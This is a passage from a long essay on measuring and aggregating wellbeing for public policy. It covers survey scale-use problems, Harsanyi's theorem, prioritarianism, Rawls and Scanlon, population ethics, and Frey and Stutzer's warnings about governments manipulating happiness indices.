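They then re-ran the calculations in 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals. These papers contain 28,522 coefficients, which are estimates of how much satisfaction rises or falls with something such as income or marriage. In the June 2026 version, about 25 per cent of the coefficients can change sign, turning an increase into a decrease or the reverse, if the steps are as unequal as people's answers suggest. The share is about 60 per cent if the steps can be any size, as long as the order stays the same.

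The 25 per cent is the share of coefficients that *some* pattern of unequal steps could reverse, and nobody knows whether people's steps follow such a pattern. 81 per cent of the coefficients belong to background factors that the original papers did not print. Among the results that those papers discussed, hardly any that were statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level could change sign under plausible steps. The example of groups A and B makes the problem look worse than it usually is, since steps with a score of only about 0.05 are enough to reverse its result.

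The sizes of effects are much less reliable. A government that wants to know how much extra income would make up for losing a job has to divide the effect of unemployment by the effect of income. In Kaiser and Lepinteur's calculation, which uses the answers of 1.2 million Americans, a person on $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year if the steps on the answer scale are equal, and anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000 if they are plausibly unequal. Across nine published studies, the average ratio of the two effects ranges from 2 to 5. Because the calculation uses the logarithm of income, a ratio of 2 means compensation of about six times a person's income, which is itself doubtful, and a ratio of 5 means nearly 150 times, which is unusable in a budget.

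### People who use the scale differently

Even if the steps on each scale are equal, Anna's ratings can't be compared directly with Ben's if her scale covers a different range of lives. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences with "calibration questions", which ask people to rate things that should be the same for everybody, such as how dark a circle is. Suppose most people rate three circles 20, 50 and 80 out of 100, and Carla rates them 35, 50 and 65. She seems to use only half as much of the scale as others do, so if she rates her life 65, it may be as satisfying as a life that others would rate 80.

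Their 3,358 respondents came from a website where people do small tasks for pay, so they do not represent the whole population. Respondents differed a lot in how they used the scale, and the differences were related to characteristics such as demographic group. About three-fifths of the variation was general, meaning that people who gave high numbers or used a wide range for one kind of question tended to do so for others. Adjusting for this hardly changed which groups appeared more satisfied with their lives, but it changed some results about anxiety. Most groups were similar in how they used the upper part of the scale, where people usually place their life satisfaction, and differed more around the middle.

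After Benjamin and colleagues adjusted for careless answers and for differences in how people use the scale, the variance in people's wellbeing (the square of the standard deviation) was less than half the variance in their raw answers. A minister who used the raw answers to measure how unequally happiness is distributed would have greatly overestimated that inequality, at least in this sample.

In comments on this work in March 2026, Kaiser (2026) called the small effect on most results good news if it holds more widely, but asked whether it would hold in other countries and in traditional surveys. More recent data from Kaiser and Lepinteur are encouraging because they show that age, sex, income and other characteristics together explain less than 6 per cent of the variation in how unequal a person's steps between points on the scale are. However, two people can both use equal steps and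 still mean different things by a score of 7.

The method also assumes that someone who uses a narrow range of numbers to rate circles does the same when she rates her misery, and that everyone sees the circles alike. Robbins could point out that we cannot see through Carla's eyes any more than we can feel her satisfaction. But it is simpler to suppose that she avoids extreme numbers than that she sees dark circles as grey, rates her height oddly and really has a flatter emotional life. Benjamin and colleagues found that their adjustment brought people's ratings of their own height closer to their actual height, which also suggests that they had measured a habit in how people answer.

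### Whether a 7 still means what it used to

Researchers can avoid comparing Anna with Ben by following Anna over time, but she may also change how she uses the scale. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) uses people's memories to correct for such changes, and concludes that Americans' wellbeing rose with the economy. In 1959, Americans rated their lives 6.58 on average. In 1964, another sample rated their present lives 6.81 and their lives five years earlier 5.92. If their memories were accurate, 5.92 on the 1964 scale meant the same as 6.58 on the 1959 scale. Each 1964 point therefore equalled 6.58 ÷ 5.92 = 1.11 points on the 1959 scale, so the 1964 rating of 6.81 corresponds to about 7.6 on the 1959 scale.

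Prati and Senik link the surveys in this way up to 2008. They also correct for people remembering the past as slightly worse than they rated it at the time. When they asked Americans to recall their satisfaction from only two weeks before, the answers were 0.12 points too low. With this correction, and assuming the bottom of the scale stayed where it was, the average American in 2008 would have scored 17.2 on the 1959 scale, which stopped at 10. If the whole scale moved up instead, satisfaction roughly doubled.

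Small errors compound because the links are multiplied together. According to Prati and Senik, one point in 2008 was worth 2.42 points in 1959, an increase of about 10 per cent for each of the nine links. If people's memories were worse than the two-week test suggests, and half of each 10 per cent were a mistake, a 2008 point would be worth only about 1.55 points in 1959.

The correction can also lower the figures. Ukrainians rated their lives about the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But in 2023 they remembered their lives in 2018 as much better, and the corrected figures show a fall of almost two points. The invasion is unlikely to have left people as satisfied as before, so the raw answers are probably misleading.

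Another possible explanation for all these answers is that Americans came to expect more as they grew richer, and so became no more satisfied. When asked about the past, they may judge their old income or house by their present expectations, without recalling how they felt. Prati and Senik accept that they cannot tell from their data whether this happened or people changed how they use the scale, and think both may be partly true. Their corrected scores did fit better than the raw scores with people's statements about whether they felt more satisfied than a year ago. But those statements also depend on memory, so this is weak evidence that the correction is right.

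### What a ministry can still compare

The safest comparisons are those that would hold despite a large error. In the American data that Kaiser and Lepinteur use, unemployed people rate their lives lower than similar people who are not unemployed, and no rescaling that keeps the order of the answers could reverse this. The finding would be wrong only if unemployed people were much harsher raters. A ministry can also be fairly confident in choosing between two therapies if it randomly assigns similar patients to them and one helps more patients at every level of the scale. And for the same reason that we can condemn Nero, it can approve a policy that spares thousands of people severe pain and slightly inconveniences a few.

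Comparisons are much less reliable when the costs are close and the programmes help different kinds of people. In the earlier example, a service for lonely people cost £5,000 per WELLBY and a scheme to keep people in work cost about £6,800. The work scheme becomes better value if a point gained by the workers is worth more than 1.36 times as much as a point gained by the lonely. The workers may start higher up the scale, where each point could represent a larger gain in happiness, and nobody has shown that the two groups mean the same thing when they answer 6. A minister may be right to fund the cheaper service, but the difference in cost is not a strong reason to do so.

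The gap of several points in reported happiness between the richest and poorest countries is probably real, although its exact size is uncertain. Plant thinks few practical conclusions would change if we knew exactly how people use the scale, but he accepts that the ranking of countries might shift slightly and that women might turn out to be happier than men, the opposite of what current research suggests. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two Nordic countries is not a good reason to copy one rather than the other. Comparisons across half a century are the least reliable, because the conclusion depends on which explanation of people's memories we accept.

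When the evidence can't show how people's scores compare, a ministry normally counts a point on one person's scale the same as a point on another's. Plant would defend this as a reasonable estimate, because being unsure how people use the scale gives us no reason to favour any particular correction. Robbins would defend it as a moral principle. If better measurements found that some people do feel more than others, a ministry that treats equal counting as an estimate would have to give those people more of the means to happiness, while one that treats it as a principle could refuse. The economist Francis Edgeworth argued for such a distribution in 1881, and he thought that men had a greater capacity for happiness than women.

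## Whether adding up welfare is the right way to combine it

Edgeworth wanted to give more to the people who could enjoy it most because he thought governments should aim for the greatest total welfare. Suppose we could accurately measure everyone's welfare on a single scale. A government could add up the numbers, but it could also give extra weight to the low ones or consider only the lowest. For a long time utilitarians hardly explained why it should add them. The philosopher Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham tells legislators to sum an act's effects on each person but never tries to justify summing. John Harsanyi's 1955 justification remains the best argument for adding.

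### How Harsanyi gets from gambles to a sum

Governments rarely know exactly what a policy will do, so in practice they choose between gambles. Harsanyi set three conditions on how people and society rank them:

- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility. We can give every outcome a number for that person, multiply each number by the outcome's probability and add the results, and he or she prefers the gamble with the higher figure.
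- Society also ranks gambles by expected utility, with numbers of its own.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, even though none of the conditions involves adding one person's welfare to another's. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with an example of dividing fruit between two people, and the same steps work for housing.

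Anna and Ben both like a farm best and a bedsit least. Anna thinks a flat is exactly as good as a 50 per cent chance of the farm with the bedsit otherwise, while Ben thinks it is as good as an 80 per cent chance. If a farm scores 1 and a bedsit 0, a flat scores 0.5 for Anna and 0.8 for Ben. On society's own scale, two farms score 1 and two bedsits score 0. We can work out the score for two flats as follows:

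1. Imagine two ways of using a coin. In the "together" scheme, heads gives both people flats and tails gives both bedsits. In the "apart" scheme, heads gives Anna a flat and Ben a bedsit, and tails does the reverse. Either way, each person has an even chance of a flat, so both are indifferent between the schemes and society must be too.
2. Two bedsits score 0, so two flats must score as much as a flat for Anna alone plus a flat for Ben alone.
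3. By the same reasoning, a farm for Anna alone and a farm for Ben alone must together score 1. If society cares equally about them, each scores 0.5.
4. When Ben has a bedsit whatever happens, he is indifferent, and Anna is indifferent between a flat and a 50 per cent chance of the farm. A flat for Anna alone therefore scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A flat for Ben alone scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
5. Two flats score 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65.

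Anyone who objects to adding up welfare must therefore reject one of the conditions, and a minor exception is not enough. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that a society which departs only slightly from unanimous preferences stays close to a weighted sum. For example, suppose that whenever nobody prefers option B to option A, society scores A no more than 2 units below B. Society's scores then always stay within 1 unit of some particular weighted sum.

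### What the numbers in the sum measure

The theorem does not fix the weights, so the difficulty of converting between people's scales remains. Suppose option A gives person 1 a utility of 1 and person 2 a utility of 0, while option B gives them 0 and 2. B has the higher total, but multiplying person 1's utilities by 3, which changes none of his choices between gambles, gives A the higher total, 3 to 2.

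Greaves accepts this objection and agrees that Harsanyi proved only that society should use *some* weighted sum. But if we can compare people's welfare, there is a natural way to choose the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, by which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Everyone's utility then has to use the same scale, so we can't multiply one person's numbers without multiplying everyone else's by the same factor.

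Amartya Sen's main objection, which is harder to answer, is that the numbers describing people's choices between gambles may not measure how well off those people are. The economist Weymark (2005), who had earlier developed this objection himself, reconsiders it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. A life with 25 units of welfare has a utility of 5. A coin toss between 100 units and none also has an expected utility of 5, so people are indifferent between the two, although the coin toss gives them 50 units on average. People this cautious can meet all of Harsanyi's conditions. In one society, two people have 25 units each. In another, the first has 100 and the second has nothing. Utilities add up to 10 in both, so the societies are equally good by Harsanyi's theorem. A utilitarian would have to prefer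 the unequal society, because its welfare totals 100 instead of 50.

In this example, Harsanyi's reasoning supports prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the recipient is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think Sen is right about this, but they argue that the theorem still links two questions that seem unrelated. If people should be cautious with their own welfare, society should give priority to the badly off. Otherwise, it should simply add up everyone's welfare.

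A utilitarian could therefore try to show that caution about welfare is a mistake. Caution about money makes sense because a second million usually improves a life less than the first, but a unit of welfare is by definition worth the same to you however many you have. It would follow that an even chance of doubling the welfare in a good life or losing all of it is just as good for you as keeping that life, which is hard to believe. The best argument for this view is indirect. Given impartiality, everyone must have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality seems the least arbitrary one to share, but this is a weak reason to gamble with a good life.

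Greaves answers Sen differently. Greaves thinks "twice as well off" was unclear before economists developed expected utility theory, just as calling one cubic package "twice as big" as another is unclear because it could mean twice the width, twice the area of each face or twice the volume. On this view, Harsanyi was entitled to use gambles to make the phrase precise, and could then show that we should add welfare in that sense. Weymark concedes that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse, who defend Harsanyi on related grounds, noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had missed, but he is not persuaded that it rescues the utilitarian conclusion.

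Some economists have looked for a mathematical connection instead. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, proves that if society also adds up how strongly each change improves people's lives, this measure must match the one based on gambles. Hosoya treats this as a warning that one of Harsanyi's conditions is much stronger than it looks. But Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) compare Harsanyi's theorem with a separately defined sum of welfare and argue that his instinct was correct.

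Even if Greaves is right, a ministry that adds up WELLBYs cannot rely on the theorem, because survey ratings are not based on people's preferences between gambles. Suppose Anna would rather have a life she rates 5 for certain than toss a coin between a life she rates 2 and one she rates 9. On Harsanyi's measure, the step from 2 to 5 must be larger than the step from 5 to 9, although the first step is three points on the survey and the second is four.

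Critics also attack the condition about unanimous indifference. Anna and Ben always end up equal in the "together" scheme and always unequal in the "apart" scheme. People who think inequality is bad in itself will prefer "together", even though Anna and Ben don't mind which scheme is used. Harsanyi could reply that choosing "together" for the sake of equality benefits neither of them, since it gives neither a better chance of a flat. But after the coin has landed in the "apart" scheme, one of them has a flat while the other is in a bedsit, and the one in the bedsit may well object.

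The economist Peter Diamond raised a related problem in 1967 about society's use of expected utility. Suppose an official has only one flat to give, and giving it to Anna is exactly as good as giving it to Ben. On Harsanyi's account, tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Anna, though most people would call the coin toss fairer. Manski lists American policies that treat people unequally but give them equal chances, including random tax audits, calls for jury service and the draft lottery for the Vietnam War. Harsanyi could say that lotteries prevent favouritism and resentment, which affect welfare. That explains why governments should use lotteries publicly, but not why tossing a coin would be fairer if nobody found out how the official had decided.

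### Three rules compared

Prioritarians also add up welfare, but they adjust each person's welfare first. If they take the square root of each person's welfare, a rise from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the total, while a rise from 15 to 16 adds 0.13. Others rank societies by the welfare of the worst-off person. The table applies these two rules and the plain sum to three societies of three people each.

| Society | Welfare | Total | Worst-off person | Sum of square roots |
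|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | 1 | 7.00 |
| Equal | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 6 | 7.35 |
| Mixed | 10, 7, 3 | 20 | 3 | 7.54 |

If the only options are the unequal and the equal society, a utilitarian chooses the unequal one, while the other two rules rank the equal one higher. Once the mixed society is available, a prioritarian prefers it, because two people's gains of 4 and 1 outweigh the third person's loss of 3, even though that loss is given extra weight.

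A supporter of the worst-off rule would reject the mixed society however large those gains were. She would also prefer 6, 6 and 6 to 100, 100 and 5.9, even though that choice leaves two people 94 units worse off each to spare the third a barely noticeable loss.

Prioritarians avoid that result but have to choose how much priority to give, and nothing about welfare makes square roots the right choice. They also need to know which lives have zero welfare. If we add 5 to everyone's number, the unequal society becomes 21, 9 and 6 and the equal one becomes 11, 11 and 11. This leaves the gaps between people and a utilitarian's choice unchanged. But the square roots add up to 10.03 for the unequal society and 9.95 for the equal one, so the prioritarian now prefers the unequal society.

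### Treating many people as one

A person can reasonably spend an unpleasant hour at the dentist to avoid weeks of toothache, because the same person suffers and benefits. Rawls complained that utilitarians reason about a whole society in this way, as though everybody's gains and losses belonged to one person. He held instead that each person has an inviolability that "even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override".

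The objection that the losers get nothing in return can't be decisive, because any rule for ranking societies will sometimes favour a policy that leaves somebody worse off. Moving from the unequal society to the equal one, for example, takes 10 units from the best-off person without compensating him. The objection is more convincing against the idea that it doesn't matter who bears a loss, or whether it falls heavily on one person or lightly on many.

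Robert Nozick illustrated the problem of who bears the loss with the "utility monster", a creature that gains far more welfare from any resources than people lose by giving them up. Suppose that each person who gives the monster everything he has falls from 10 units of welfare to 0, while the monster gains 100. Each sacrifice raises the total by 90, so a government that wants the highest total should sacrifice everyone to the monster.

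Prioritarians do better here, but perhaps not well enough. If they add up the square roots of people's welfare, each sacrifice takes away 3.16 from the total. The first adds 4.14 for the monster and the second adds 3.18, so both are improvements, though the second only barely. The third would add only 2.68, so a prioritarian government would stop after feeding the monster two people.

Utilitarians can answer that no such creature exists, and that our reactions to it are unreliable. We probably picture a greedy man rather than a being whose life really gets ten times better whenever ours gets worse. This reply is fair for monsters, but it does not apply to ordinary people who differ in how much they gain from money.

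T. M. Scanlon's best-known case, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is about weighing one person's large loss against small losses to many others. A worker called Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station during a World Cup match and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by stopping the broadcast for fifteen minutes. If Jones would lose 1,000 units of welfare by waiting until the match ends, and each viewer would lose 0.001 from the interruption, a million viewers' losses equal his. With 100 million viewers, their total loss would be 100 times his, so a utilitarian would have to leave him there until the match ends.

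Scanlon thinks we should free Jones at once, no matter how many people are watching. On his view, people can object to a principle only on their own behalf, and no viewer's objection is nearly as serious as Jones's. The viewers cannot strengthen their case by adding up their small complaints, since nobody experiences the total.

But it is hard to reject adding entirely. If we compared complaints only one at a time, we would have no reason to rescue five drowning people instead of one. Scanlon avoids this by counting people when their complaints are equally serious. But suppose we can save either one person from losing an arm or a thousand people from each losing a hand. Losing an arm is worse, but surely we should save the thousand hands. If we allow that, the puzzle about the oyster and Haydn returns. We could keep choosing groups a thousand times larger whose members each suffer slightly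 less, until we reached the football fans. Anyone who wants to free Jones must therefore refuse to add at some step.

The case for adding is also stronger before the accident. Every broadcast carries some risk that a technician will be hurt, and over enough matches somebody probably will be. If no number of viewers could outweigh one person's agony, it seems a government should ban live television. Scanlon's supporters can reply that technicians may reasonably accept a tiny risk in return for their wages, whereas Jones has not accepted an hour of shocks. This is a good reply, but it makes our duty to Jones depend on whether we decide before or after the accident. Jones's case is strong evidence against adding up trivial pleasures to outweigh agony, but much weaker evidence against adding up harms of similar seriousness, as a health ministry does when it decides how many hip operations to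 fund.

### Does the sum favour equality in practice?

Utilitarians often say that critics worry too much about distribution, because total welfare tends to be higher when money is shared fairly evenly. Suppose two people's welfare equals the square root of their income in thousands of pounds. If they share £50,000 equally, their welfare totals 5 + 5 = 10. If one gets £40,000 and the other £10,000, it totals 6.32 + 3.16 = 9.49.

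The philosopher Harry Frankfurt doubted that extra money always does less good as people get richer. For example, the last £100 someone needs for a new boiler may help her more than the first £100 she saved. In *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, the philosopher Venkatesh accepts that such thresholds may exist, but cites evidence that reported wellbeing and health both generally improve less with each extra pound.

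Venkatesh adds that people suffer from being poorer than those around them. Someone who can afford the bus may be ashamed to take it if all her friends have cars, and she may lose touch with them when they go on holidays she cannot afford. Redistribution could therefore raise total welfare even if it made everybody slightly poorer in money. A government that aimed only to make the poorest as rich as possible could not accept such a policy. Venkatesh admits that comparisons between countries do not consistently show lower life satisfaction where incomes are more unequal, but he thinks studies within countries are better evidence and mostly support him.

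He also argues that utilitarians have a reason to oppose social hierarchy. Where people treat a rich man's welfare as more important than a poor man's, officials will tend to give the rich man 4 units when they could have given the poor man 5, so total welfare will be lower.

This makes utilitarianism more egalitarian than its reputation suggests, but whether it favours equality in a particular case depends on how much welfare each person gets from money. In *Equality of What?*, Sen discussed a disabled person who gets half as much welfare from any income as someone else. If we double the other person's welfare at every income in the example above, the highest total comes from giving the other person £40,000 and the disabled person £10,000. Their welfare is then 12.65 and 3.16. The person who was already worse off gets less money *because* he gets less welfare from it. Under the worst-off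 rule, the amounts would be reversed and both would have 6.32. Venkatesh accepts that utilitarians prefer money to go to those who will enjoy it more, but says this does not undermine his general argument unless the rich systematically enjoy it more than the poor. He may be right about a tax system as a whole, but maximising total welfare would still give the disabled person less money.

Venkatesh's boldest reply is that egalitarians should not care how welfare itself is distributed. He imagines a rich and powerful man whose migraines make his life worse than that of the woman who cleans his office. Nobody who campaigns for equality wants to cut her wages for his benefit. This is awkward for someone who wants everyone to have the same amount of welfare, but less so for a prioritarian, who can say that a little more money would do the man almost no good and that he needs treatment for his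 migraines.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi had a second argument for adding, first published in 1953. He thought that to judge a society impartially, we should ask what we would choose if we had an equal chance of being each of its members, with that person's tastes and circumstances. Average welfare is 7 in the unequal society from the table and 6 in the equal one. An observer who wants the highest expected welfare therefore picks the unequal society and accepts one chance in three of living at 1. But if her utility is the square root of welfare, she picks the equal society, where her expected utility is 2.45 rather than 2.33. Sen's objection therefore applies to this argument too.

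In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) used a similar thought experiment against utilitarianism. In what he called the original position, people choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, their talents or even their own idea of a good life. Rawls argued that they would reject any principle that might give some of them worse lives merely because others gained more. They would instead choose equal basic rights for everyone, and allow inequalities of wealth and authority only if these benefited everyone, especially the least advantaged. By the least advantaged he meant the social group with the least income, opportunity and similar goods, not the person with the lowest welfare.

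Harsanyi and Rawls disagree mostly about how to choose when we know so little. Harsanyi gave his observer an equal chance of being anybody. Rawls thought people in the original position had no basis for assigning probabilities. He also thought they had a lot to lose, since under some principles they might belong to a persecuted religion, and little to gain, since his own principles already guaranteed a decent life. He concluded that they should judge each principle by its worst result.

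In 1975 Harsanyi replied that nobody could live by Rawls's rule of judging each option by its worst possible result. Someone in New York with a dull, badly paid job could not fly to Chicago to take a much better one, because the plane might crash. Rawls intended his reasoning for choosing a society's basic institutions, not for everyday decisions. But the objection also applies if we imagine choosing between two constitutions. Under one, everybody's welfare is 3.1, and under the other, 1 per cent of people have 3 and everybody else has 9. The worst result is slightly better under the first, but it would be strange to choose it to avoid a small risk of losing 0.1. Rawls's rule is more attractive when the worst result is slavery or starvation.

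The original position cannot settle by itself whether to add up welfare, because whoever designs it must decide what the people in it know and how cautiously they choose. Rawls acknowledged this, and proposed revising either the description of the choice or our moral judgements until they fitted together. Someone who already finds it acceptable for one person to have a welfare of 1 so that another can have 16 may revise the description as Harsanyi did.

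### How many people, and which ones?

In all these examples the same people exist whatever the government does. Suppose instead that a country could have 10 million people with a welfare of 8 each or 100 million with a welfare of 1 each, where 0 means a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The smaller population has the higher average welfare, but the larger one has the higher total, 100 million against 80 million.

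Derek Parfit thought that adding up welfare leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion. If only the total matters, then for any population with wonderful lives, there could be a better one in which vastly more people have lives barely worth living. Some people accept this conclusion, and say we underrate the larger population because we imagine its lives as miserable or cannot grasp how many there are. Most philosophers have tried to avoid it.

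Giving up the total is not enough, because Parfit found another route to the same place:

1. Start with ten million people at 8.
2. Add ten million others at 4. Their lives are well worth living and nobody else is affected, so this does not seem to make things worse.
3. Now suppose all twenty million have 7 instead. Total, average and equality are all higher than in the previous step, so this seems better.
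4. Twenty million people at 7 therefore seem at least as good as ten million at 8. By repeating such steps, we can reach an enormous population at a level just above 0.

Someone who counts only the average rejects the second step, since the extra people lower the average from 8 to 6. Harsanyi's imaginary observer, who wants the best chance for herself, would also favour the average. But averaging has stranger results. If ten million people live in torment at −8, adding ten million more at −6 counts as an improvement, because it raises the average to −7. And if ten million people live at 8, adding a million people whose lives are not worth living, at −2, would be better than adding ten million with good lives, at 5, because the average would fall to 7.09 instead of 6.5.

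We could instead subtract some level, such as 2, from each person's welfare before adding. The 100 million people at 1 then contribute −100 million, and the smaller population scores much higher. But adding ten million people at 1, who are glad to be alive, lowers the score by 10 million, while adding a million people at −5 lowers it by only 7 million. So we would again have to prefer adding the miserable lives.

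The choice between average and total welfare can matter even when nobody is born or dies. Suppose a man with a welfare of 4 moves from a country where the average is 5 to one where it is 7, and his welfare rises to 6. Nobody else's welfare changes, but he lowers his new country's average. A government that tries to maximise the average welfare of its residents has a reason to keep him out.

Foreigners who stay in their own countries raise a larger problem. Venkatesh notes that inequalities of wealth and income are much larger between countries than within them. If an extra pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, a British government that wanted the greatest total welfare for humanity would spend much of its budget abroad. Utilitarians can defend some preference for fellow citizens, because governments usually know their own people's needs best and their own people can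 hold them to account. But this probably does not justify spending as little abroad as most governments do. Rawls avoided the problem at first by working out principles for a society that he treated as isolated from all others.

Harsanyi's theorem does not help with future people, because it assumes a fixed population and different policies lead to different people being born. Parfit showed why this is also a problem for those who, like Scanlon, look for a person with a complaint. Suppose a government uses up the country's resources, and people two centuries later live at 3 when others could have lived at 7. The policy changed who met whom and when they had children, so the people at 3 would not have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, none of them can say that it made them worse off. A utilitarian can still say that the government chose the worse future. But if future people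 count equally and there are enough of them, their interests may outweigh those of everyone now alive.

Rawls left animals out of his theory because a contract covers only relations between persons, though he called our treatment of them a question of the first importance. Utilitarians cannot easily leave them out. Bentham thought that what matters about an animal is whether it can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk. Suppose a country raises a billion chickens a year, and each loses the equivalent of a hundredth of a WELLBY by living in a cramped shed. The total loss is 10 million WELLBYs, or £130 billion a year at the Treasury's price of £13,000 per WELLBY. The true figure could be far smaller, and surveys cannot settle it because chickens cannot rate their lives from 0 to 10. But officials who leave chickens out of the total are treating the loss as zero.

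## What happens when a government adopts a welfare target

The officials in most of the examples so far were honest and wanted only to make people's lives go better. But a minister who decides whether chickens count in the total may also need farmers' votes at the next election. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer think that happiness policy goes wrong by relying on officials being honest and well-meaning. They have done a good deal of happiness research and signed a call for national happiness statistics, but they conclude in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2008) that it should not be.

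### What officials would do with the index

Frey and Stutzer describe a government that cares about three things: the happiness of the population, the private benefits of holding office, and its party's ideology. It also needs enough votes to stay in power, so it pursues its own aims when it is safely ahead but turns to winning votes when the election looks close. It maximises happiness only if the policies that win votes also make people happy. Suppose a drainage scheme would add 500 WELLBYs by preventing floods in fifteen years, while a cut in fuel tax would add 100 this spring. A minister in a close race will choose the tax cut if voters would reward it but not the drainage scheme.

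If voters judge a government by a happiness index, the government has a reason to raise the index even if doing so improves nobody's life. *The use of happiness research for public policy* (Frey and Stutzer, 2011) lists some ways to do this. Officials can change how much each part of the index counts. They can also decide whether the survey covers prisoners, the mentally ill or people living in the country illegally, and how to treat people who don't answer. Suppose 95 per cent of a population rate their lives 7 on average and the other 5 per cent rate theirs 3. The overall average is 6.8. If the survey leaves out the unhappy 5 per cent, the average rises to 7, although nobody is any happier.

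Governments have manipulated other statistics. In the 1980s, the British government based its headline unemployment figure on the number of people claiming benefits, so official unemployment fell whenever it restricted who could claim. The economist Paul Gregg reported the charge that all but one of the many changes affecting the count had lowered it. When countries had to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP to join the euro, several, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to qualify. Frey and Stutzer connect such cases with Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government uses it for control.

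Citizens could cheat too. If the government sends more money to unhappy regions, people gain by understating their happiness. In a region with an average of 7, the average falls to 6.6 if one person in ten answers 3 instead of 7. A single answer hardly affects the result, so most people would probably not bother unless a mayor or a local newspaper organised them. People are much more tempted to lie when their own money depends on their answer. Frey and Stutzer imagine courts that award more compensation to accident victims who are slow to get used to their injuries. Victims would then have a reason to claim they were still miserable. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, knows of no way to design a happiness survey that gives people an incentive to answer honestly.

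This evidence shows that governments manipulate important figures, but all of it comes from statistics other than happiness. Few governments have tied much money to a happiness index, so we do not know how badly they would manipulate one.

### Having a say

People also care about how a government reaches its decisions. Frey and Stutzer found that people report more satisfaction with their lives in Swiss cantons where citizens have stronger rights to propose laws and vote on them. The difference is larger for Swiss citizens than for foreign residents, who live with the results but cannot vote. This suggests that people value taking part for its own sake, but it is not conclusive, because citizens and foreigners differ in other ways too.

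Stutzer also cites an experiment in which the economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either through representatives or by a direct vote of all the villagers. Both groups chose much the same projects, but people who had voted were much more satisfied with the choice, expected to benefit more and were more likely to think it fair. Random assignment makes this better evidence than the Swiss comparison, although the experiment measured satisfaction with a project rather than with life.

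A utilitarian can accept all this and add the pleasure of voting to the total. But Frey and Stutzer also object that maximising an index reduces citizens to "metric stations" that supply readings. A woman who rates her life 4 has told the ministry that something is wrong, but not what she wants it to do. Her rating does not let her propose a law, debate one with her neighbours or vote the minister out. She may also want something other than happiness, such as freedom or a life that pleases God.

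Frey and Stutzer would use happiness research to inform democratic decisions. Some of these decisions set basic rules, which they think citizens should agree on before they know who will gain. An accident victim who adapts quickly will oppose a rule that pays him less, but before an accident nobody knows whether he will have one or how fast he would recover. Other decisions belong to everyday politics. Stutzer and Reto Odermatt found that European smokers who want to quit are more satisfied with their lives under a comprehensive smoking ban, but less satisfied when cigarette taxes rise. Members of parliament can use both findings in debate, but are not required to follow them.

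Voters who are not bound by a welfare target have a practical advantage, because they can decide on other grounds when the evidence about welfare conflicts. One study of Britain's 1972 increase in the school-leaving age found that the extra year of education made people more satisfied with their lives, and a later study found that it made them less satisfied. A ministry required to maximise satisfaction would have had to change its mind about the extra year when the second study appeared.

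Frey and Stutzer would still publish national and local happiness figures so that voters can compare governments, and they suggest that a body as independent as a central bank might collect them. Their proposal reduces the pressure to cheat but doesn't remove it, because ministers still have a reason to manipulate the figures if voters punish governments for bad ones. The independent body would help, but Frey and Stutzer admit that nobody has tested how well it would work.

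### Is GDP any safer?

Defenders of happiness targets can reply that every important statistic can be manipulated. Governments can revise GDP by including more or less of the shadow economy, and the British example involved unemployment figures, not happiness. Frey and Stutzer agree, and say their argument is no reason to maximise GDP instead. The reply therefore works against critics who would replace happiness with output, but not against those who think a government should have no single target.

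An auditor can check a company's reported sales against its invoices, but no similar record exists for checking how happy people say they are. However, universities can afford to run their own happiness surveys and embarrass a government whose figures look too good, whereas few could recalculate GDP. Frey and Stutzer point out that cheap surveys also make it easy for a party to produce a rival index that suits it and confuses voters.

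### Government House utilitarianism

The Indonesian villagers were happier with their projects when they had voted, although the voting hardly changed which projects they got. A government that cared only about total happiness could apparently do just as well by holding a vote, ignoring the ballots and announcing the result it preferred, as long as nobody found out. It would also have to hide its goal if people would be happier not knowing it.

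In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, because some acts do good only if they remain rare or if few people hear of them. Many other exceptions to moral rules need no secrecy. Someone who lies about how he voted in a secret ballot can recommend that everyone do the same, because such lies help to keep ballots secret. Sidgwick applied his conclusion to itself, writing that the opinion that secrecy can make an action right "should itself be kept comparatively secret". A utilitarian might even want most people to reject utilitarianism, because they would make bad calculations with it. Sidgwick found this paradoxical, but he thought that honest people would rarely have good reason to act on it, and that the problem would vanish in a society of enlightened utilitarians.

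Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams use "Government House utilitarianism" for arrangements in which a utilitarian elite controls a society whose majority may not share its beliefs. The name refers to the residence of a British colonial governor, usually called Government House. Williams had already criticised such arrangements in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). If the public makes non-utilitarian demands, the elite can ignore them, but then it has to stay in power by some means other than responding to the public. It can also prevent such demands by bringing people up to want only private things. Williams calls the situation "inherently manipulative" and thinks it would very probably require coercion.

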